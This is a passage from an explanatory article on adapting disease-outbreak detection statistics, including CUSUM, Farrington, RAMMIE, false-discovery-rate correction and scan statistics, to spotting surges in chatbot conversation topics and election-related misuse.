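| Rule | Outbreaks caught, 1 false alert in 200 days | Outbreaks caught, 1 in 1,000 days |
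|---|---|---|
| C1 | 53% | 27% |
| C2 | 53% | 40% |
| C3 | 60% | 47% |
| Negative binomial CUSUM, 7-day baseline | 87% | 80% |
| Negative binomial CUSUM, 28-day baseline | 100% | 93% |

The CUSUM caught more outbreaks at both settings, and its lead was larger at the stricter one. The seven-day version did nearly as well as the 28-day version, so most of the CUSUM's advantage came from the rule rather than from more history.

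EARS was faster. At the looser setting, C3 caught 40% of outbreaks on their first day, compared with 27% for the 28-day CUSUM. By the end of the first week, C3 had still caught 40%, while the CUSUM had caught 60%. Watkins and colleagues found no significant difference between individual EARS and CUSUM rules when they scored speed and sensitivity together.

The study's definition of success makes every rule look slightly better than it is. It counted an outbreak as caught if a rule raised an alert on any day of it, and the outbreaks lasted more than five months on average. A rule that fired at random on one day in 200 would catch about half of them, so some of the EARS results at the looser setting may be luck. Random firing on one day in 1,000 would catch only about 15%, so the stricter setting is the better test, and the CUSUM did much better there. With only 15 outbreaks, the exact percentages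 are uncertain.

Long outbreaks also suit a rule that accumulates evidence, so the CUSUM would suit a slow rise in requests for fake election notices over a campaign. C2 is probably better for questions after an attack, which may surge and fade within two days. A company can run both on the same series with little computation, provided it counts their false alerts together.

Google searches about flu resemble chatbot questions more than disease reports do, but the evidence from them is harder to use. Pervaiz and colleagues found that rules based on the normal distribution, including EARS, gave early warning of 37% of flu epidemics, while Poisson and negative binomial rules averaged between 55% and 76%. But the normal-distribution rules raised false alarms in 11% of weeks without an epidemic, compared with 18% to 28% for the others. The researchers didn't compare the rules at equal false-alarm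 rates, so the Poisson and negative binomial rules may have given more early warnings simply because their thresholds were lower.

### Harms too rare for a sample

No alarm rule can make up for very low counts. In Anthropic's September sample, 0.002% of conversations broke its election policies, or about five in the week. If the company set an alert at 12 or more violations a week, an ordinary week would trigger it about 0.55% of the time under the Poisson model, or about once every three and a half years. If violations doubled to an average of ten a week, the alert would fire in only 30% of weeks, so a lasting doubling would go unnoticed for more than three weeks on average.

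Lowering the threshold to nine would catch the doubling in two-thirds of weeks but produce a false alert about every 15 weeks. A CUSUM would make better use of several weeks of data, but an election campaign may not allow that much time. Overdispersion makes all of these figures too optimistic.

A larger sample is the real remedy. With about 20 cases expected in an ordinary period, a line at 33 gives a similar false-alert rate and catches a doubling nearly nine times in ten. Twenty cases are a useful minimum for deciding what a sample can monitor:

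- For daily monitoring with 35,700 conversations, a topic needs a share of at least 0.056%. Elections have nine times that.
- For weekly monitoring with 250,000 conversations, the minimum is 0.008%. Election violations have a quarter of that.
- To notice a doubling of election violations within a day, the sample would need about a million conversations a day.

At Clio's 2024 price, false matches are a bigger obstacle than cost. They would far outnumber real violations, so the alarm rule should count only conversations that a second, more careful check has confirmed.

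Some harms need full screening however common they are, because the company has to respond to each case. A service that samples 35,700 of its 10 million daily conversations will miss 279 of every 280 people who ask for help with a bomb or describe abusing a child. OpenAI found signs of suicidal planning among 0.15% of its weekly users, which is frequent enough to count in a sample of ordinary size, but a company that relies on sampling can't offer a crisis line to the people it misses.

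## Setting a baseline when the surge is expected

On Election Day 2026, a daily sample of 35,700 conversations would have included about 1,790 about elections or voting, far above the September alarm line of 263. The alert would have shown reviewers a surge they already expected, but not whether 1,790 was a normal count for that day or whether automated accounts had produced a third of those conversations.

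A company can instead forecast the surge and alert only when the count departs from the forecast. The approach also works well in ordinary weeks. In *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) tested C1, C2 and C3 against a CUSUM that summed a model's forecast errors instead of the raw counts. The CUSUM did significantly better in all of their scenarios.

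The forecasts usually come from a regression model, which uses past data to estimate how much each known influence, such as the day of the week, raises or lowers the count.

### The Farrington method

Health officials in England and Wales have used a regression baseline since the early 1990s to check weekly laboratory reports of infections. The method takes its name from the statistician Paddy Farrington. A revision known as Farrington Flexible, which *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) summarises, works in five steps:

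1. Fit the model log μ = θ + βt + δ to the past five years of weekly counts. Here μ is the expected count in week t, θ the general level, β the trend and δ an adjustment for one of ten periods of the year. Because the model uses logarithms, its terms multiply the count, so a δ of 0.7 doubles it.
2. Estimate the overdispersion. The model is "quasi-Poisson", meaning that the variance is φ times the mean, and φ comes from the data.
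3. Reduce the weight of past outbreaks. If a week's count was more than about 2.58 standard deviations above the expected count, divide its weight by the square of that distance. A week five standard deviations too high then counts one twenty-fifth as much as an ordinary week. Fit the model again with the new weights.
4. Calculate an upper limit, U, that an ordinary week would exceed only rarely, usually one time in 200.
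5. Calculate the exceedance score, X = (count − μ) / (U − μ), and produce an alert if X is 1 or more.

In the September election series, μ is 182 and the variance is four times the mean, so U is about 258. A count of 220 scores 0.5, and a count of 296 scores 1.5. Because the score divides each excess by the largest excess attributed to chance, officials can rank alerts about common and rare diseases in a single list.

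The original method used seven weeks from each past year, centred on the current week of the year, or about 35 weeks of data per forecast. The revision uses all the weeks and discounts high counts less readily. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested both on series they built from 20 years of real reports. The false-alert rate was 1.63% for the original and 0.76% for the revised version that sets U with the negative binomial distribution. The revision also caught fewer outbreaks, 51% against 57%. Both caught 83% of those that lasted seven weeks or more, so the extra outbreaks the revision missed were mainly shorter ones. Even the original missed about half of the one-week outbreaks, and the peak of an election surge is shorter than a week.

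Reducing the weight of past outbreaks keeps one event from hiding the next, a problem C1 had after the German salmonella outbreak. But it also nearly erases elections from the model's history. By this formula, Election Day 2026 would be about 36 standard deviations above the September baseline and would get less than a thousandth of an ordinary day's weight, so it would barely change the model's prediction for the next election. The company has to add a term for elections to make use of past ones.

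### RAMMIE, a model for daily counts

For daily data from family doctors, emergency departments and a telephone helpline, English officials use a model called RAMMIE ("rising activity, multi-level mixed effects, indicator emphasis"). Morbey (2016), in *Beyond aberration detection*, gives the formula:

log μ = log(total) + β₀ + βX + u + v

The total is the day's overall activity, such as all calls to the helpline, or the number of patients the system covers. Including it in the model as an offset makes the expected count rise in proportion to the total, which is useful when some clinics fail to report. For the same reason, officials analyse some series as percentages of all calls or consultations, as *Developing influenza and respiratory syncytial virus activity thresholds for syndromic surveillance* explains.

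X contains the day of the week, the month, public holidays and known changes to the system. One such change was the introduction in July 2013 of a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of diarrhoea in infants. Without a term for the vaccine, the model could have kept predicting the old number of sick children, and a new outbreak might have stayed below the alarm line. Morbey stresses that everything in X is predictable, so an election date would qualify but a terrorist attack would not.

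The terms u and v are adjustments for a region and for a local area within it. They are random effects, which means the differences between areas are assumed to follow a common distribution. An area with little data therefore gets an estimate close to its region's, while an area with plenty of data gets one based mostly on its own data. A chatbot company could do the same with states in a country, so that a few odd days in Wyoming don't distort its baseline. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) added random effects to Farrington Flexible to monitor sick leave across companies.

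RAMMIE produces a "historical" alarm if a count is unusually high for the time of year, and a "spike" alarm if it has risen significantly over the past two weeks. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution* applied the method to air pollution in London and Paris, using two years of data for the historical threshold. During an election campaign, questions about voting might be high for the time of year throughout October, but the spike alarm could still detect a sudden rise caused by a false story about voting machines.

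### How the methods compare

Noufaily and colleagues tested RAMMIE, Farrington Flexible and EARS on simulated data. They created 100 seven-year versions of each of their 16 series, with realistic weekly patterns, seasons and public holidays. They added an outbreak lasting about three weeks to the last 49 weeks of each version, and repeated the test with outbreaks of four sizes.

The researchers ran RAMMIE on daily counts and the other methods on seven-day moving totals, because health agencies usually apply those methods to weekly data. Their version of RAMMIE had no regional terms, since the simulated data had no regions, but it had a trend term that the official version lacks. EARS-NB is a variant of EARS that uses Poisson and negative binomial models.

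| Method | Average false-alert rate |
|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 1.9% |
| EARS-NB | 3.1% |
| RAMMIE | 4.7% |
| C1 | 7.8% |
| C2 | 16.6% |
| C3 | 18.8% |

Among the first three methods in the table, RAMMIE was the most likely to raise at least one alert during an outbreak, and it typically did so two to three days before the others. Farrington Flexible was the most likely to miss an outbreak, especially a small one, but once it had detected one, it raised alerts on more of the remaining days. Noufaily and colleagues recommend RAMMIE where early warning matters most, Farrington Flexible where each daily alert has to be as accurate as possible, and EARS-NB as a compromise. The type of series made little difference to the ranking, so they advise using the same method for every series.

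RAMMIE's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because the methods had different false-alert rates. A rule that fired at random on 4.7% of days, RAMMIE's rate, would fire at least once during a three-week outbreak 64% of the time. At Farrington Flexible's rate of 1.9%, it would do so 33% of the time. However, the study counted any alert outside the three-week outbreaks as false, and some of RAMMIE's false alerts came from series with simulated waves of flu or hay fever, which officials might well want to know about.

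The moving totals explain much of Farrington Flexible's delay. If a count doubles for one day, a seven-day total rises by only a seventh. A company preparing for an election should therefore model daily counts, whichever method it uses to set the upper limit.

### Adding the election to the model

A model for election conversations could have the following form:

log(expected count) = log(all conversations) + level + trend + day of week + days until the vote + product launches

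The term for days until the vote needs a separate value for each of the last few days before the vote and the days just after it, because the count changes quickly then. A smooth curve is enough for the earlier weeks. Questions about how to vote and questions about who won should have separate series, since the first falls as the second rises.

As in the Farrington method, the terms multiply together. Suppose Tuesdays raise the count by a factor of 1.1, Election Day by 8 and a new voting feature by 1.2. If the ordinary level is 182, the expected count on Election Day is 182 × 1.1 × 8 × 1.2, or about 1,920. A company that forgot about the new feature would expect only about 1,600.

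English officials can estimate the effect of a public holiday quite well because they see several every year. A launch happens once, so the model can't estimate its effect until some days later. The timing can make this harder. By 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, ChatGPT was showing users official information about registration, deadlines and polling places, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Interest in the election was presumably rising anyway, so a model fitted to those two weeks could hardly separate the effect of the feature from that rise. Releasing such a feature before a primary, or in some states earlier than in others, would give the company a comparison.

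A launch can also distort the denominator. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in England's COVID-19 data. The team adapted Farrington Flexible to daily cases in 316 local authorities, with a term for each day of the week and the number of tests as the offset. When secondary school pupils began regular testing in March 2021, the number of tests jumped and the proportion that were positive fell. About a week later, testing declined, the proportion rose again, and the system gave more areas a "red" rating. The team concluded that the variation was spurious, removed the offset and monitored the number of cases alone.

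The same could happen to a chatbot company that launches a popular coding tool. If the tool brings in 30% more conversations and none are about elections, the election share falls from 0.51% to 0.39%. When those extra conversations stop, the share rises by 30% without any change in voters' interest. The company can avoid this by dividing by the number of conversations in a part of the product that the launch doesn't affect.

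### Forecasting from very few elections

The multiplier for Election Day is the hardest number to estimate. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected the share of election conversations to increase, but published no figure. The table shows the multipliers an outsider could have derived from public data, applied to the September level of 182.

| Basis for the forecast | Multiplier | Expected count |
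|---|---|---|
| Oregon's rise in its primary month | 1.4 | 255 |
| Anthropic's 2024 election figures | 2 | 364 |
| May primaries, if the whole effect fell on one day | 8.8 | 1,600 |
| Actual result | about 10 | about 1,790 |

The Oregon figure that freesystems used for its forecast and the 2024 figures are averages over several weeks, so they understate a one-day peak. They give a number close to the result only if every extra conversation in a primary month is assumed to have come on a single day, and nothing in the public data supports that assumption. A company with its own daily figures for each state wouldn't have to guess about the timing.

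Even good daily figures leave a wide range if they cover few elections. Imagine a company that has recorded three, with multipliers of 4, 8 and 14. Their geometric mean is 7.7. Because the terms multiply, the company should calculate the uncertainty from the logarithms, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. The 95% range for a fourth election extends from the mean divided by e^h to the mean multiplied by e^h, where

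h = 4.30 × 0.63 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 3.1

The figure 4.30 comes from the t-distribution and is large because there are only three observations. The resulting range runs from about 0.3 to 170. At the upper end, elections could be the topic of almost 90% of conversations without causing an alert. Ten elections with the same spread would narrow the range to 1.7–34, which is still very wide.

Standard software may not reveal this problem. With only one past election in the data, the fitted multiplier can match that day exactly, and its reported error will reflect only ordinary daily noise. Because a single election can't show how much elections differ, the company has to add that uncertainty itself.

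Several other sources can narrow the range:

- **Primaries.** They are numerous and fall on different dates, so they can show how quickly questions rise and fall around a vote. They are less useful for predicting the height of the peak, because only the most engaged citizens vote in most of them. A model with random effects can combine the states' curves, leaving the step from a primary to a general election as the main unknown.
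- **Other countries.** A recent foreign election may show how people use the current product around a vote, but the ballots and the voters differ. It is better evidence for when the surge starts and ends than for its size.
- **Search data.** Searches from earlier midterms can show how Election Day compares with late September. The company still has to translate searches into conversations, and Google Flu Trends shows how such a relationship can drift.
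- **The latest counts.** In the COVID-19 system, the typical forecast error was about 40 cases a day for the next day and 103 for two weeks ahead, when areas averaged 216 cases a day. A forecast made on the eve of an election should likewise be much better than one made in mid-October.

A company can also compare series with each other instead of forecasting the national total. *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Reis, Kohane and Mandl, 2007) modelled the relationships between streams of health data. The models detected local outbreaks better than a standard time-series model and were more robust to unpredictable shifts, such as changes in how people use health care during major public events.

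Suppose one state usually accounts for 5% of the country's election conversations. If the national sample contains 1,790 such conversations on Election Day, about 90 should come from that state. With a variance-to-mean ratio of 4, the alarm line would be at about 145, so a count of 200 would stand out even if nobody had predicted the national surge. This method would miss a false story that spread evenly across the country, because each state's share would stay the same.

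### Ten times the misuse at the same rate

Misuse also needs an expected level, and choosing one takes more than multiplying everything by ten. Assuming again that all the violations fell within the election topic, September's conditional rate was about 0.39%.

Suppose a company carefully screens a million conversations a day. On a September day it would find 20 violations among 5,100 election conversations. Under the Poisson model, the alarm line for the count is 20 + 3 × √20, or about 33. The rate has its own line, which depends on the number of election conversations, n:

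0.39% + 3 × √(0.0039 × 0.9961 / n)

The line is at 0.65% with 5,100 election conversations and 0.48% with 50,000, because a larger denominator makes the rate more precise. The table applies both lines to four possible Election Days.

| Day | Election conversations | Violations | Conditional rate | Count alert | Rate alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 5,100 | 20 | 0.39% | No | No |
| Misuse grows in step | 50,000 | 196 | 0.39% | Yes | No |
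| All the extra users are ordinary voters | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% | No | No |
| Voters plus a small campaign | 50,000 | 100 | 0.20% | Yes | No |
| Voters plus a large campaign | 50,000 | 400 | 0.80% | Yes | Yes |

When misuse grows in proportion to traffic on the topic, the safety team should treat the count alert as a reason to bring in more reviewers that day. The unchanged rate suggests that the mix of users hasn't become more hostile, so the team has no particular reason to look for an organised campaign.

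If flagged violations grew faster than conversations about the topic, that would be a reason to look for a campaign. The cause could also be a new way around the model's safeguards or a classifier that had begun to mislabel ordinary questions. Reviewers would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to find out which.

A team that watched only the rate would miss the small campaign, because the extra voters' requests dilute it. The count would trigger an alert, but it would also do so if misuse had only grown in step with traffic on the topic.

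A better expected level lies between these cases. Dividing by election conversations assumes that misuse grows in exact proportion to them, while a fixed count assumes that it doesn't grow at all. The model can estimate the relationship instead:

expected violations = 20 × (election conversations / 5,100)^γ

If γ is 1, misuse grows in proportion, and if γ is 0, it stays fixed. With γ at 0.5, the expected number of violations on Election Day is 63 and the alarm line is about 86, so the small campaign, with 100 violations, would cause an alert. Primaries, debates and other recent surges could provide an estimate of γ, but it would be rough because there are so few violations. Overdispersion would raise all of these alarm lines.

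### When the forecast hides an attack

A forecast that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low, because it produces no alert, just like a quiet day, while a low forecast produces a false alert that reveals the mistake. People planning to manipulate an election also know its date, and they have good reason to act when the company expects a surge.

The size of the hiding place depends mostly on the uncertainty of the forecast. For an expected count of 1,790 with a variance-to-mean ratio of 4, the standard deviation is

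√(4 × 1,790 + (c × 1,790)²)

where c is the forecast's typical error as a proportion of the count. If the forecast is perfect, c is 0 and a line three standard deviations up is at about 2,040. With a typical error of 20%, the line is at about 2,890, and with 50% it is at about 4,490.

A forecast error of 20% would be very good, given how far apart the public forecasts for 2026 were. But it could still hide 1,100 extra conversations in the sample, or about 310,000 on a service with 10 million conversations a day. On an ordinary day, with the alert line at 263, an attack of about 23,000 conversations would trigger an alert.

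Narrower topics reduce this problem. Suppose ten of the 182 election conversations in the September sample were about closed or relocated polling stations, and the company expects 100 on Election Day. A false rumour adds 150. In the broad series, these are hard to detect among 1,790 others. In the narrow one, with the same 20% error and the same overdispersion, the count of 250 is well above the line at 185. However, narrow topics have small counts on ordinary days, and somebody has to think of them beforehand.

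The company should track misuse in a separate series and shouldn't raise the expected level of misuse just because the topic is growing. That way, even if the forecast for election conversations is twice as high as it should be, the alert threshold for violations can stay the same. This works only as well as the classifier does, since a campaign that looks like ordinary questions won't appear in the misuse series.

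Updating the forecast creates a different danger, because an attack that begins a few days before the vote will raise the latest counts and lead the model to predict a larger surge. The COVID-19 system reduced this risk by leaving the most recent 14 days out of its baseline. A company could save the forecast it made two weeks before the election and compare each day's count with both that forecast and the updated one. If the count is normal by the new forecast but far above the old one, reviewers should find out where the extra conversations came from.

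Unusually low counts should trigger an alert too. If the company expected 1,790 election conversations and finds 900, the forecast, and therefore its upper limit, may have been too high. The classifier may also be missing new slang, or part of the service may have failed.

Monitoring for the most serious harms should not use an expected level. The English system ignores a disease with fewer than five cases in four weeks, but Enki and colleagues note that some diseases are so dangerous that every case requires investigation. A credible plan to attack a polling station also requires investigation, however many people are asking about polling stations that day.

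## Watching thousands of topics, including ones nobody listed

An alarm rule that works well on one series can overwhelm a company with false alerts when applied to thousands. Suppose the company tracks 1,000 topics in each of 10 countries, and its rule has a 1% false-alert rate per series per day. On an ordinary day, it will get 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100 false alerts on average.

English health officials work at a similar scale. Their software tests more than 12,000 series a day and raises about 100 alarms, according to Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*. Officials decide that about one alarm in 1,000 needs public health action, or roughly one every ten days.

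### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction makes every test stricter. The company chooses an acceptable chance of a false alert for the whole day and divides it by the number of series. For a 5% chance across 10,000 series, each series gets a false-alert rate of 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.0005%. The company can then expect a false alert on about one day in 20.

The correction makes detection less sensitive, especially for small topics. If a topic averages four conversations a day in the sample and follows the Poisson model, a 1% rule flags it at 10 conversations without the correction and at 16 with it.

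Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of alerts that are false. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate a p-value for each series, which is the chance of a count at least this high if nothing unusual is happening.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate, q. With m series, the line for the p-value in position k is k × q / m.
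4. Find the last p-value in the list that is on or below its line. Raise an alert for that series and every series above it in the list.

The table applies this to ten invented topics on the day after an earthquake, with q at 10%.

| Position | Topic | p-value | Line | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earthquakes | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | Emergency shelters | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | Power cuts | 0.034 | 0.03 | Yes |
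| 4 | Blood donation | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | Flights | 0.090 | 0.05 | No |
| 6–10 | Five other topics | 0.31 or more | 0.06–0.10 | No |

Power cuts miss their own threshold but still cause an alert, because blood donation, which is lower in the ranking, meets its threshold. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would require a p-value of 0.01 or less for every topic, so only earthquakes and shelters would cause alerts.

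The method helps most when many series rise together. With 10,000 series, the threshold is 0.00001 for the smallest p-value but 0.0005 for the fiftieth smallest. The method doesn't help when only one new topic rises, because that topic has to meet the first threshold, which is as strict as Bonferroni.

Even at a rate of 10%, fewer than nine in ten alerts may be real over a year. On a day with no real event, every alert is false, and the method only limits the chance of any alert to 10%. With one real event a month, reviewers would still see false alerts on about three other days each month.

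### What happens when topics move together

Topics are rarely independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001) that the method still works under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high count in one series makes high counts in others more likely. Counts for earthquakes and power cuts are probably related in this way.

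Shares of conversations can break the condition, because a surge in one topic lowers the shares of the others. A stricter version of the method allows for any kind of dependence, as Bonferroni already does. The stricter version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 series, so a q of 10% becomes about 1%.

Dependence also makes false alerts cluster. The uncorrected rule would still average 100 a day, but an unnoticed product change could raise hundreds of series on one day, and the next few days could bring almost no false alerts. A real event may likewise cause 30 alerts, which the correction treats as 30 discoveries even though reviewers have only one event to investigate.

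The tests also repeat every day indefinitely, and statisticians have tried to control the false discovery rate over the whole sequence. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that one approach can be slow to detect late changes because its threshold keeps rising. *e-GAI* (2025) points out that a popular family of methods has proven guarantees only when tests are independent or positively dependent, a condition rarely met in practice. Newer methods avoid this condition, but a company would probably do better to correct each day separately and accept a known number of false alerts a month.

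### Adding related topics together

Adding up related series can strengthen a weak signal, whereas stricter thresholds only reduce false alerts. Suppose a hierarchy groups ten narrow topics, such as road closures and smoke, under "emergencies", and each topic normally has four conversations a day. The table shows how often two different rises would occur by chance under the Poisson model.

| What happens | Chance, in one narrow topic | Chance, in the total |
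|---|---|---|
| All ten topics rise from 4 to 7 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 90,000 |
| One topic rises from 4 to 16 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 25 |

A company should test for rises in the total as well as in narrow topics, because a broad rise can be too small to detect in any single topic and a concentrated one too small to detect in the total. Noufaily and colleagues explain how RAMMIE does this for geography, with separate thresholds for local, regional and national counts.

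A detector can also group neighbouring places. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009) added each Western Australian postcode's hepatitis A cases to those of the postcodes bordering it. The whole state had only 0.2 cases a day, so single postcodes nearly always had none. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their model caught more simulated outbreaks than a CUSUM did. At 5%, the two were about equally sensitive and the CUSUM was faster. The methods differed in more than the grouping, so this is only weak evidence that grouping helps.

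The imaginary wildfire from earlier shows the benefit. In that example, 50 of the 250,000 sampled conversations came from residents of the affected county. If the company has no wildfire topic, these might split into 15 about road closures, 12 about smoke, 10 about power cuts, 8 about shelters and 5 about insurance. Fifteen extra conversations would be hard to see in a national count that averages 300. But if the county normally has one conversation a day about emergencies of any kind, a jump to about 50 would be obvious.

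### Scanning the map and the topic tree

Fixed groups work only if the event fits them, and a fire can cross a county line. A scan statistic instead tries a huge number of overlapping groups and reports the most unusual. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, built one for New York's emergency departments that needs only the cases themselves:

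1. Draw a circle on the map, up to 5 km in radius, and combine it with a period of one to seven days ending today. Repeat this for every centre, radius and length of period.
2. Calculate the expected count, μ, for each combination. For one postcode on one day, this is the postcode's 30-day total × the city's total that day / the city's 30-day total. Add these up over the circle and the period.
3. Where the actual count, c, is higher than μ, calculate the score (c / μ)^c × ((C − c) / (C − μ))^(C − c), where C is the number of cases in the whole city over the 30 days.
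4. Keep the combination with the highest score.
5. Shuffle the dates among the cases and search again for the highest score. Do this 999 times. If the real score beats nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The shuffling also corrects for multiple testing, because each shuffled data set goes through the same search as the real one.

In a replay of past data, the scan found 63 visits for diarrhoea over two days in 17 postcode areas of the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where 34.7 were expected. A signal this strong would occur by chance about once every five and a half years. Diarrhoea visits then rose sharply across the city. Kulldorff and colleagues think that four of their five strongest signals were early local signs of citywide outbreaks. However, the first runs also produced strong signals that came from hospitals with missing data.

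The scan would also find the wildfire. On the day of the fire, the sample has 300 conversations about wildfires, 50 of them from the county. Suppose the previous 29 days had 725, including one from the county. The expected count is 51 × 300 / 1,025, or about 15, so the actual count is more than three times as high. Leaving the day of the fire out of the baseline would lower the expected count to only 0.4, so including it makes the scan more conservative. The 250 conversations from onlookers don't hide the county's surge, because the scan compares the county with the rest of the country on the same day.

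A topic hierarchy can replace the map. The tree-based scan, which drug-safety researchers use to look for side effects, tests single topics and whole branches in one search. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of a search that covers both one bowel disorder and all diseases of the digestive system.

*Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes how New York's health department used such a scan on the family tree of coronavirus variants. Each week, the software looked for any branch whose share of cases had recently grown. On 22 June 2023, it searched 200 variants and branches in just over four minutes and picked out EG.5.1, which had 11 cases against an expected 2.5. Seven weeks later, the World Health Organization named its parent, EG.5, a "variant of interest".

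In a year of similar searches for salmonella, the scan found 17 clusters. Fifteen were worth investigating, and the other two appeared because a laboratory had sequenced more than one sample from the same patient. Chatbot data has the same problem when one person opens many chats, because shuffling treats those chats as independent events. A company should therefore scan accounts rather than conversations.

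The scan also depended on cases being labeled with the names of variants. It detected a group of variants called BQ only after a software update assigned cases to it, when BQ had already been spreading in New York for more than a month. A company's topic tree has the same weakness.

### Comparing whole samples of text

A company can look for change without naming any topic by comparing today's conversations with an earlier sample. One way is to train a classifier to predict which sample each conversation came from, then test it on conversations not used in training. If the samples are alike, it will be right about half the time. With 2,000 test conversations, half from each sample, accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance on about one day in 100.

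Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples of conversations using embeddings instead of a trained classifier. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.42 and 0.44 within the samples and 0.40 between them, the result is 0.42 + 0.44 − 0.80 = 0.06. Samples from identical populations would give a result near zero. Shuffling conversations between the samples shows how large a difference chance can produce.

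MAUVE, developed to compare machine-written text with human text, also starts from embeddings. It clusters them, calculates the share of each sample that falls into each cluster, and measures how far each sample's distribution is from various mixtures of the two distributions. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions match.

Because these methods cover every possible topic at once, they are weak at detecting a small one. Suppose a new event is as prominent as the midterms were on Election Day, accounting for 5% of today's conversations, and nothing else has changed. The best possible classifier can recognise that 5% but can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy can't exceed 52.5%, just short of the 52.6% line.

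The wildfire accounted for only 0.12% of conversations, which would raise accuracy to 50.06%. Detecting that increase would take about four million test conversations. Measures other than accuracy can require fewer, but a series counting wildfire conversations would jump from 25 to 300 in the ordinary sample.

### How much prompts drift without an event

Whole-sample scores also move without any notable event. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using English WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. They made 192 comparisons between different times, user groups and places, each with 1,000 prompts per side, and used random splits as a baseline.

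They also tested whether the differences affect a model's answers. For each comparison, they trained one model on prompts from a different time, group or place, and another on prompts that matched the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answer.

| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.96 | – | – |
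| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different times | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The score of 0.54 across time is far below the 0.96 for random splits, so prompts drifted. Both the drift and the losses grew with the gap between training and test. But a model with older training data still won 37% of comparisons, which suggests a modest disadvantage. The results for groups and places look much worse.

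Part of that contrast probably comes from the design. In the tests across time, the matched model trained on every period up to and including the test period, so much of its data resembled the older model's. In the tests across places, the matched model trained only on prompts from the place being tested. Some frequent users also sent near-identical prompts from a template. A model trained on those prompts would have an unusual advantage on similar ones, so a few such users could make two cities look very different.

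The findings have other limits for a company watching for events. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots, and all the prompts were in English. The "months" are 12 equal-sized batches of prompts in date order, so they can show gradual drift but would blur a two-day surge. In the small selection of prompts that Seegmiller and Preum read, later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. The score can therefore fall because people have learned to write prompts differently, even if they still ask about the same things.

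A company should compare each day's conversations with those from a recent day of the same kind, such as a Tuesday with the previous Tuesday, and set its threshold from the differences between many ordinary pairs of Tuesdays. If it compared them with last year's conversations, it would see a difference every day.

### Letting the monitor guess what changed

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, try to combine the breadth of a whole-sample test with the sensitivity of a named topic. Before each new text arrives, their software uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, and places a bet on it. The bet's return, r, is the new text's score on the guessed feature minus the average score of a set of texts from before the change. The software updates its total, M, after each text:

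new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr)

Here λ limits the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, the average return is zero and M grows by about one per text, so an alarm set at 1,000 will go off after 1,000 texts or more on average. If something has changed and each bet gains 10%, M reaches 1,000 after only 48 texts. A company that samples 35,700 conversations a day and accepts one false alarm a month would need to set the alarm at about 1.07 million, which the same bets would reach after 121 texts.

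In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical detector used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, and it ended up with one about the restaurant's atmosphere. The second text experiment used clinical notes that an AI tool wrote before and after an update. The update changed the notes' whole structure, and detectors using embeddings detected it sooner than the question-based one. Staff still found the questions more useful because they showed what had changed.

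These changes were much larger than most events would cause. The method's guarantee also assumes that texts are independent and stable before the change. Chatbot conversations vary by weekday, so a company would first have to remove that pattern. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a proposed question may describe something that only occurs alongside the real cause.

### Spotting a new topic

A new cluster is easier to act on than a change in an overall score, because reviewers can see what it is about. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (2025) describes a system that assigns each customer call to a large topic, a small topic or a catch-all group for calls that fit no topic. A small topic that keeps growing signals a new trend. Growth in the catch-all group is harder to interpret, so the system sorts that group into smaller clusters.

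*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a similar rule for chatbots, in which a sustained rise in conversations that fit no cluster triggers a new round of clustering. The paper leaves measuring the rule's error rates on real traffic to future work.

The catch-all share is probably too insensitive to use alone. Suppose 5,000 conversations in a sample of 250,000 (2%) normally fit no topic, and an event adds 250. With a variance-to-mean ratio of 4, the standard deviation is 141, so the rise is less than two standard deviations. But if the company clusters the unmatched conversations every day, 250 about the same unfamiliar town should stand out.

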